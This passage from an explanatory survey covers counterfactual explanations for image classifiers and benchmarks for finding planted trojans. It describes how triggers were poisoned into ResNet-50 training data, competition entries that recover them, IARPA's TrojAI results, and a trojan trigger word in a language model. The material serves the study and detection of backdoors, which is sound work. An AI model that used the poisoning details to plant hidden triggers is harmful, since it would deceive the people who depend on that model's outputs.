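The training made little difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas, because the classifier labeled every retina from the ordinary generator "healthy". A possible drawback is that the penalty only requires the classifier to produce the same output for both pictures, which the generator could partly achieve with faint textures that people overlook.

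The user study in *Explaining in Style* tested whether people could see and describe the changes. In the first part, participants watched two animations of one coordinate changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same coordinate. They were right 91.6% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 65.0% to 91.0% of the time with a baseline that chose coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2 by their relation to the labels.

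In the second part, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the perceived-age classifier. All but one of the StylEx coordinates had at least one word that every participant used, compared with fewer than half of the baseline's coordinates.

These are good results for readability, but the participants never had to say what the classifier was using. They were also asked for only one change, so if the glasses coordinate had made the skin look slightly older too, they would still have written "glasses", even though the older skin might have been what raised the score.

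### Why counterfactuals should stay near real images

A classifier can behave unpredictably on images unlike any in its training data. If an edit adds a moustache and also makes the face look artificial, either change could cause the classifier to assign a new label. Most methods are therefore designed to keep the edited image close to the range of real images, which researchers call the data manifold.

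Dombrowski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, approach this through geometry. One version of their method uses a normalizing flow, a generator that also runs backwards, so that each image has exactly one code. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) writes an edit of this kind as

*x′* = *F*⁻¹( *F*(*x*) + *p* ),

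where *F* turns the image into its code, *p* is the change to the code, and *F*⁻¹ turns the new code back into an image. Nothing is lost in redrawing, but the flow can also draw noise, so it does not rule out unrealistic images.

The protection comes from how the flow scales its code. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a well-trained flow stretches or shrinks each direction to match.

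For example, suppose real faces vary in smile *u* with a standard deviation of 1, and in a faint texture *v* with a standard deviation of 0.01. The flow generates *u* = *z*₁ and *v* = 0.01 *z*₂. The classifier's score is *u* + 5*v*, and it labels a face "smiling" when the score is above 0. A face with *u* = −1 and *v* = 0 has a score of −1.

- An attack that follows the gradient in the image itself raises *u* by 0.04 and *v* by 0.19. The smile barely changes, and the texture ends up 19 standard deviations from its normal value.
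- A search that follows the gradient in the code raises *z*₁ by about 1 and *z*₂ by 0.05. The smile changes by a full standard deviation and the texture by a twentieth of one.

This is the earlier *J* *J*ᵀ*g* argument, with distance measured by how much real images vary. The classifier gives the texture five times the weight of the smile, but the counterfactual shows only the smile. The counterfactual fairly explains the classifier's decisions on ordinary photographs, where the texture hardly varies, but it isn't evidence that the classifier ignores the texture.

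Staying near the data does not prevent errors either, because a classifier can generalise badly in a small region of realistic images, and a counterfactual search may end up there. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020), for example, searches near an image's latent code for adversarial examples that keep the original image's structure.

### Filtering a pixel attack

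*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents ACE, a two-stage method that aims to produce visible changes without adversarial training. It leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a filter in front of it during the search.

In the first stage, ACE adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model, and gives the cleaned image to the classifier. Write *F*_τ for this filter, where τ is the amount of noise. A PGD attack of 50 steps, with no fixed size limit, then looks for the image *x′* that minimises

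*L*( *F*_τ(*x′*), *y′* ) + λ *d*(*x′*, *x*),

where *L* is the loss for the new class *y′* and *d* is the distance from the original. Most pixel noise does not survive the filter, so the attack has to make changes that the diffusion model will keep. Too much noise would make the diffusion model redraw the whole face, so for one set of faces ACE goes only 5 steps into a 50-step process.

The filter can still alter details unrelated to the decision, such as the hair in an attack aimed at a smile. In the second stage, ACE makes a mask of the regions that changed most, redraws only those regions, and restores the original image everywhere else. The mask also shows people where to look for the changes.

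The explanation depends on the choice of distance *d*. ACE tends to make small, local edits when *d* is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and broader edits when *d* is the straight-line distance. Two engineers who choose different distances could therefore get different but correct explanations for the same classifier and photograph.

ACE changed the label in more than 99% of cases for smile and age in CelebA. It was less reliable on ImageNet, where its success rate ranged from 47% to 97% across three pairs of classes. Jeanneret and colleagues say that ImageNet classifiers are still difficult to explain, partly because the classifiers also use the object's surroundings.

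They also tested two of their explanations in front of a camera. Many edits that changed "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the label changed as predicted. Other edits suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident in that label.

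As with copy/paste attacks, the real photographs are much better evidence than the edited images alone. But the researchers chose the two weaknesses after browsing the counterfactuals, and they report no success rate across a group of people. A frown also changes the eyes and forehead, so it's unclear which part of the expression mattered.

### Faster edits with a dictionary

Searches like ACE's are slow because they compute gradients through a diffusion model many times. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) replaces the search with a single calculation. Its method, DiDAE, starts from the list of numbers that CLIP or a similar network computes for an image. It treats this list as a sum of directions from a dictionary, each of which should stand for one concept, such as blond hair. DiDAE changes the amount of one concept, and a diffusion model generates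 an image from the result.

To decide how far to move, DiDAE first approximates the classifier with a linear score. Suppose a photograph has a score of 3, and each unit of a concept lowers the score by 0.5. The label flips after 6 units, when the score reaches 0. The January version went twice as far, to a score of −3. For a concept that hardly affects the classifier, this could require a very large step and produce an unrealistic picture.

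*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, full version October 2026) moves each concept only to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. If that limit is 4 units away, the score falls to 1 and the label stays the same. The picture then shows that changing this concept alone, within its normal range, was not enough to change the label.

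The October paper compares DiDAE with SCE, a slower method from the same research group that follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier. The classifiers under attack had learned a planted spurious feature. "Confirmed flips" is the share of images to which a separately trained copy of the classifier also gave the new label. "Gain" is the share of the remaining error that disappeared after training on the counterfactuals. It was measured on real test images, except for the squares, where the test images were generated.

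| | Per second, DiDAE / SCE | Confirmed flips, DiDAE / SCE | Gain, DiDAE / SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 47.8 / 0.02 | 81.9% / 92.1% | 77.0% / 90.6% |
| Blond hair | 14.3 / 0.02 | 58.9% / 96.5% | 35.5% / 23.4% |
| Tumours in tissue | 0.35 / 0.02 | 58.3% / 43.0% | 35.0% / 22.2% |

DiDAE is faster on all three tasks, by a factor of 17 to about 2,400. Its quality is mixed. The tumour result is uncertain because DiDAE's gain had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs, and SCE ran only once.

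In January, DiDAE's confirmed flip rates were only 17.5% on squares and 42.0% on blond hair. Part of the later improvement probably comes from a change in the test, because SCE's rate on squares also rose, from 36.0% to 92.1%.

### A shortcut involving rail tracks

Because DiDAE is fast, it can also test many concepts on a classifier and rank them. Bender and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, using a public dictionary of 6,144 concepts. They used a linear approximation of the classifier to narrow these down to a few candidates. For each candidate, DiDAE generated edited images, and a flip counted only if the classifier itself changed its prediction and the concept had changed in the intended direction.

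The top concept, automatically named "bin", changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The next concepts were "tracks", with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that graffiti is a spurious feature for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The pictures showed that the name "tracks" was imprecise, because the concept was a central view down a receding railway line. Often no car was left in the picture, but the classifier still predicted "freight car".

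There is little evidence that this matters in practice. Among photographs with tracks, the classifier had mislabelled only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Retraining on the counterfactuals raised its average accuracy across the combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. Bender and colleagues add that the edits often redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, so the flips do not isolate the effect of the tracks. New photographs of passenger cars, taken from between the rails and from the side, would be a better test.

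A planted flaw gave clearer support for the ranking. The researchers filtered the training photographs so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat", and the water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed flips. Generating the images was important because the concept "hertfordshire" flipped the linear approximation 309 times, the second most of any concept, but only four of those flips were confirmed.

### An audit with dermatologists

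In medicine, it may take an expert to describe how a counterfactual image differs from the original. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking skin lesions. They generated counterfactual versions of skin images and asked dermatologists to identify medically meaningful differences.

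Dermatologists use some of these attributes themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Colour balance can become a spurious feature when clinics use different equipment. In Camelyon17, the tissue dataset in the table above, slides from one hospital look pinker and slides from another look more purple. If one hospital treats more cancer patients, a classifier can learn to predict cancer from the tint instead of from signs of the disease.

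Experts can precisely describe what the generator changed, but some of those changes may not affect the classifier. If the generator darkens the pigment and shifts the colour balance together, a dermatologist may correctly list both even though only one affects the classifier. Colour balance is easy to check separately because ordinary software can shift it in a real photograph without changing the lesion's shape or pattern.

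### How a readable counterfactual can mislead

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) added a watermark to every photograph in a dataset of faces. In the training data, the watermark was bold on 98% of smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. They show two counterfactuals that change "not smiling" to "smiling". One turns up the mouth, and the other makes the watermark bolder without changing the mouth.

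The researchers call the first counterfactual true and the second false, because only the first shows a person who is now smiling. The false one is more useful for debugging because it reveals the shortcut. A classifier trained on these photographs averaged only 51.3% accuracy over the four combinations of smile and watermark, about as good as guessing, but an engineer who saw only the true counterfactual might conclude that the classifier looks at mouths. A counterfactual shows one change that is enough to alter the answer, and there may be others.

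Another problem is entangled edits, which change several correlated properties at once. A generator trained on the same photographs, where smiles nearly always appear with bold watermarks, might learn to change both together. In the blond-hair test, an older method with only one direction per classifier changed hair colour, apparent gender and make-up in a single edit.

Separating such changes takes four versions of the image, as in this invented example:

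| Version of the face | Score for "smiling" |
|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 |
| Smile added | −1.5 |
| Watermark made bolder | +0.5 |
| Both | +1.0 |

The combined edit raises the score by 3 points, and the watermark accounts for 2.5 of them. Someone who saw only the first and last versions would probably mention the smile, because it is the most noticeable difference.

Restricting the edit to one region can help, as in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), but if the region is too small, the edit may look unrealistic or fail to change the label. Restricting the edit this way also cannot separate properties that share pixels, such as age and complexion. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses causal relationships to avoid spurious changes. Using this approach for debugging requires care, because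 a method that rules out changes to a watermark cannot reveal that the classifier depends on it.

The generator may also be unable to draw the relevant property. This was obvious with retinas, because images from the ordinary StyleGAN2 never changed the classifier's decision. The problem is harder to notice when the generator can draw a weaker feature instead, because the search succeeds and the engineer sees a readable change that is not the classifier's main reason. A simple check is to have the generator redraw the photograph without any edit. If the classifier's confidence changes a lot, the generator has lost or added something that matters.

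Finally, a faint texture may cause the flip while people notice only a more visible edit. In the October comparison, ACE and a related method changed most blond-hair labels through low-contrast changes. Only 32.7% of ACE's flips also appeared in the separately trained copy of the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues' success rates did not include this check, though those rates came from different classifiers and tasks.

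An edit can pass the check without being meaningful. On the same task, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over to the copy, but many of its images had mask-like patterns and textures that no longer looked like a face. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would also pass. Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to the gain after retraining, and acknowledge that they have not run a blinded study in which people judge the images. Compressing or slightly blurring each counterfactual, as Shapira and colleagues did with faces, would also help expose flips that depend on fine texture.

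### Using false counterfactuals to repair a classifier

Delzer and Bender also tested whether counterfactuals can remove a shortcut. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher looks at each counterfactual and decides whether the true label has changed. If the only change is a bolder watermark, CFKD adds the picture to the training set with its original label, "not smiling". The classifier is then trained on more faces that have a bold watermark but no smile.

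CFKD was compared with four other methods, all applied to the same ResNet-18 classifiers. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, where a group is a combination of class and spurious feature. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high error. P-ClArC removes the spurious feature's direction from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it. The table gives accuracy averaged over the groups for five of the nine tests.

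| Task | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, watermark tied to both classes | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender tied to both classes | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer, hospital tied to both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer, hospital tied to one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
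| Stage of ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two. In the remaining test, on cancer, average accuracy was unchanged and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

These figures probably make CFKD look better than it is. Bender helped to develop it, and DFR had to reuse training images where its designers recommend new ones. CFKD's teacher was also a second classifier rather than a person, and it was trained on data without the spurious correlation. An engineer who had such data could train on it directly. The four other methods had help too, because they were given correct group labels for the images. When the researchers estimated those labels automatically, the other methods usually did worse, and for four of the nine datasets the estimates were too poor to use.

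## Measuring whether people can find a known flaw

Delzer and Bender knew that their classifier had learned to rely on a watermark because they had added the watermark themselves. Engineers who examine an ordinary classifier have no known flaw to check their findings against. If they decide that coloured circles make it label bees as flies, they can test that description, but they still won't know how many flaws they have missed.

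A trojan is a flaw planted on purpose so that a known trigger, such as a smiley face pasted into a photograph, produces a known wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 and measured how often people could identify the triggers from pictures produced by various methods. These trojans are in the network's weights, unlike SAIA's simulated flaws.

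In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper said that trojans are convenient because researchers can choose any trigger. Casper also compared them to spurious features, since both cause unexpected outputs. However, trojans are somewhat less realistic, because few natural flaws involve an emoji.

### Twelve trojans in one network

The researchers poisoned a small share of the ImageNet training photographs and trained the network on the whole set twice more. They used three kinds of trigger:

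- **Patch.** They pasted a picture 64 pixels square into one in every 3,000 photographs and changed the label. They varied its colours and position and blurred its edges, so that the network could not simply learn to detect a sharp-edged square.
- **Style.** A program redrew one in every 3,000 photographs in the texture of another picture, such as a pile of jellybeans, and the researchers changed the label.
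- **Natural object.** The researchers left the pictures alone. They used a detector to find photographs that already contained, for example, a fork, and relabelled about one photograph in 1,500 for each object.

The last column of the table gives how often the trigger produced the planted answer on photographs that the network had not trained on.

| Trigger | Kind | Source photographs | Planted answer | Success rate |
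|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
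| Fork | Natural object | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Four of the triggers work only on one class of photograph, because some real failures depend on a combination of features. To plant these, the researchers balanced each relabelled photograph with one from another class that had the same trigger and kept its correct label. The network therefore had to learn that a green star changes the label of a wallet but not of a dog.

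The natural-object triggers are probably the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet similarly learns to associate forks with food. They work less often than the other triggers, perhaps because real forks vary more in size, angle and surroundings than pasted patches do.

Poisoning lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points. An engineer who saw only the final accuracy would have little reason to suspect a trojan.

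### Highlighting the trigger in a photograph

A flaw is easiest to find when the engineer already has a photograph containing the trigger. Saliency methods mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced the classifier's answer, so they should mark the patch. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. They measured the correlation between each method's map of important pixels and the true position of the patch across 100 photographs. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the network.

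Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector, though five others did modestly better on average. Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the classifier's score changes, so it suits a compact patch. The researchers warn that it is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

Even a perfect saliency map would help only someone who already has a photograph that shows the flaw. Casper told Filan that it may be simpler for that person to look at the data directly. An engineer who sees ten photographs of wallets labelled "orangutan", each with a green star on the wallet, can probably spot the trigger without a map. When nobody has such a photograph, a method has to construct the trigger from the network alone.

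### What a thousand people recognised

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that construct triggers. Each method made 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on that method's own objective. They ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each method and one that showed the pictures from all nine. Nobody took more than one survey. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight options the pictures most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

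The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind. The "generator attack" is the 2021 method that searches BigGAN's internal activations.

| Pictures shown | Patch | Style | Natural object | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Generator attack | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
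| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation, target class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-level patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, target class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |

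Feature visualisation optimises a picture to activate one neuron as strongly as possible, without starting from a photograph. The two versions aimed at the target class had the same objective but scored 37% and 12%. They differ in how they represent the picture. One uses a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours smooth shapes, while the Fourier version builds the picture from waves. The choice of representation can evidently matter as much as the objective.

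The generator attack did much better than pixel-level patches on natural objects, by 80% to 25%, but the two were almost level on patch triggers. A plausible reason is that BigGAN was trained on photographs, so it can generate something like a sandwich more easily than a flat green star. People recognised the star in 37% of surveys for the generator attack and 63% for the pixel-level attack. Training a generator on ordinary pictures makes its output easier to read, but it may also keep the search away from unusual triggers, a drawback Casper pointed out to Filan.

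SNAFUE, which selects natural pictures that affect the network the same way as synthetic patches, could not show an emoji missing from its collection. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE included the right one among its ten pictures in only two cases.

Different methods worked for different triggers. With the generator attack, 98% of people identified the fork but only 10% identified the strawberry. With the fine-tuned generator, 1% identified the fork and 69% the strawberry. The researchers conclude that engineers should use several methods together. But the survey that showed people the pictures from all the methods averaged only 2 percentage points higher than the best single method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each of the twelve triggers, at least one method did better alone than the combined set, probably because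 misleading pictures drew people away from the right answer. Engineers who use several methods therefore need a way to tell which pictures to trust.

No method reliably revealed the style triggers. TABOR, an older method for reconstructing trojan triggers, had the highest style score, at 27%, but its pictures looked essentially like random noise. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. The methods probably failed in general because several of them search for a small patch, which can't reproduce a style that changes the whole photograph, such as jellybeans. Showing people real photographs redrawn in each style would help test whether the questions themselves are too hard.

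Because surveys are expensive, the researchers also gave the questions to CLIP. CLIP's average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods, while people scored between 12% and 47%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP because, for most methods, the researchers gave it the ten pictures one at a time and averaged its confidence, whereas people saw all ten together. CLIP also dates from 2021, so this result is poor evidence about how well current models could replace people.

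### Fine-tuned generators and the 2024 competition

The original generator attack produces one patch per search. In the fine-tuned version, Casper and colleagues adjusted BigGAN's weights until it produced many different patches that fool the classifier. They could then quickly generate patches and screen them for the most effective ones.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the 49% record with a new method. Yun and colleagues set a new record by improving the fine-tuned generator. They trained it with a penalty for patches that resembled the target class, and selected the best patches from several runs.

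Yun and colleagues also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Planting a trojan can make a network confuse the target class with other classes that look like the trigger. For instance, a network that has learned to label forks as cicadas might also give "cicada" a higher score on pictures of similar utensils. For natural-object triggers, they checked whether the network assigned a generated patch to one of these newly confused classes.

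Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, produced words instead of pictures. It trains a linear map *W* from CLIP's space into the activations of the network under examination. For a word with CLIP direction *t*, it calculates

*s* = *g* · *W t*,

where *g* is the gradient of the target class's score with respect to those activations. A large *s* means that adding a little of the concept to the activations would raise the score. TextCAVs calculates *s* for both the trojaned network and a clean one and ranks words by the difference. In an invented example for "spoonbill", "beak" might score 0.8 in both networks, while "donut" scores 0.5 in the trojaned network and 0 in the clean one. "Donut" would then rank higher, although "beak" has more influence on the class.

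Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation optimises pixels directly and rewards variety among the resulting pictures, so that some might show the trigger instead of the target class. They found that maximising the class score alone tended to hide trojans behind the features the network had learned for that class in ordinary training. Their entry came fourth in the final ranking in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, behind Yun and colleagues' entry, Moore and colleagues' FEUD method, and TextCAVs.

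In a separate challenge, entrants could use any method to identify four secret natural-object triggers, with one guess for each. The table shows the guesses, with wrong ones in italics.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of trigger | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
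| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

Two of Nguyen's wrong guesses are obviously related to the target class, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. Earlier tests of SNAFUE had the same problem.

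Both entries that found all four triggers used a clean network for comparison. Engineers who fine-tune a public model can compare it with the original, but natural flaws usually arise in ordinary training, so there is no earlier version without them. A second network trained on the same photographs may have the same flaw, as Mu and Andreas found when blue water misled several scene classifiers. The entries by Moore and colleagues and by Tagade and Rumbelow still found three of the four triggers each without a clean network.

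*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) used auditing games to test whether auditors could compare two models, one clean and one with a hidden flaw, and tell which was flawed. For image networks, auditors using methods based on adversarial attacks identified the flawed model every time, though they had hints about the flaw.

### Making recovered triggers readable

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year program called TrojAI to detect and remove trojans. In its final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, judge that working backwards from a wrong answer to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach to detection. But the recovered triggers often lack identifiable features or combine them in ways people cannot recognise. FEUD was an attempt to fix this, and works in three stages:

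1. A search finds a patch that produces the target class. Penalties discourage noise and resemblance to the target, and another term increases contrast.
2. A program based on CLIP writes a caption for the patch.
3. A diffusion model redraws the patch with the help of the caption.

The penalty on resemblance needs examples of what to avoid, so Moore and Shriver's code uses five pictures that show typical features of the target class.

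People identified the triggers from FEUD's pictures 45% of the time on average. Reese and colleagues' figures for individual triggers average 59% for patches, 63% for natural objects and 13% for styles. FEUD therefore did better than the 2021 generator attack on patches but worse on natural objects. Reese and colleagues report no survey of the patches before redrawing, so it is unclear how much the captions and the diffusion model helped.

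The captions suggest how redrawing can go wrong. The caption for the clownfish trigger correctly mentioned a clownfish, and 92% of people identified it. The caption for the apple trigger described someone holding a blue and green object, and only 3% chose the apple. The caption for the jaguar style trigger described a dog standing in grass. The target class was "vizsla", a dog breed, so the search had probably drawn the target despite the penalty. A diffusion model can turn such a patch into a clear picture of the wrong thing, which may mislead an engineer more than an unclear picture would.

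Reese and colleagues also looked for a readable sign of a trojan inside a language model. The model had learned to output the word "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and checked whether the trigger changed which features were active. It did in several layers, but so did "talkative", a control word with no planted effect, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had found a feature for the trojan.

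A reconstructed trigger can help detect a trojaned model even if people can't tell what the trigger shows. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (2025) reconstructs triggers using a diffusion model guided by the classifier. It reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than other methods on BackdoorBench, a standard set of trojaned models. That accuracy measures how well the triggers separate trojaned models from clean ones, not whether people could name what the triggers show.

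### How far the scores apply to natural flaws

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than real flaws. In their 2024 report, they accept that many real flaws are unlike trojans but defend the benchmark as a basic "sanity check".

The results give some reason to think that a trigger's strength does not by itself determine whether people can find it. People shown the generator attack's pictures recognised natural-object triggers more often than patch triggers, although the natural objects work less than half as often. Four of the five competition entries also named the chair, which works only 17.6% of the time. These comparisons are imperfect because the kinds of trigger differ in other ways, and a trigger with a low success rate may still have a strong association in some photographs.

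Reese and colleagues tested the effect of trojan strength more directly, using automatic detectors on question-answering language models. Most of the weaker trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, below the usual minimum of 0.75. The detectors did almost as well on these as on trojans of the usual strength, with a median drop of less than 0.05 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people could describe the weaker trojans.

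A more serious difference from ordinary debugging is that the search started with the planted answer. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw in a thousand-class network would have to try every class as a target, or almost a million source-target pairs if the flaw affected only one source class. Most of the pictures would show no planted flaw, but people might still see one in them. The survey could not measure these false alarms because every question had a correct answer. Adding pictures from clean networks and a "none of these" option would help measure them.

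Multiple choice also makes the task easier than describing a trigger from scratch. Casper and colleagues concede that it can make a failed method look successful, as with TABOR's noise. They tried to limit this by choosing alternatives with similar colours or meanings, but this may sometimes have made the questions too strict. FEUD's caption for the strawberry described a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it, but only 17% of people chose the strawberry. An engineer with that caption could have pasted several kinds of fruit into photographs of red wolves and seen which one made the classifier answer "goose". Survey participants couldn't test their guesses, so in this respect the scores may underestimate what engineers could achieve.

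Entrants had to guess the secret triggers without a list of options, and 15 of their 20 guesses were right. But the entrants were specialists who could run their own experiments, and all four triggers were natural objects, the kind that people using the best methods had identified most easily.

Twelve triggers are too few to rank the methods reliably, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may depend on details of the design. On average, the generator attack scored 17 points higher than pixel-level patches and 10 points higher than the best feature visualisation. If we treat the triggers as a random sample, the standard errors of these differences are about 12 and 10 points respectively. Surveying more people would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because most of it comes from differences between triggers. A better benchmark would use many more triggers, planted in several networks.
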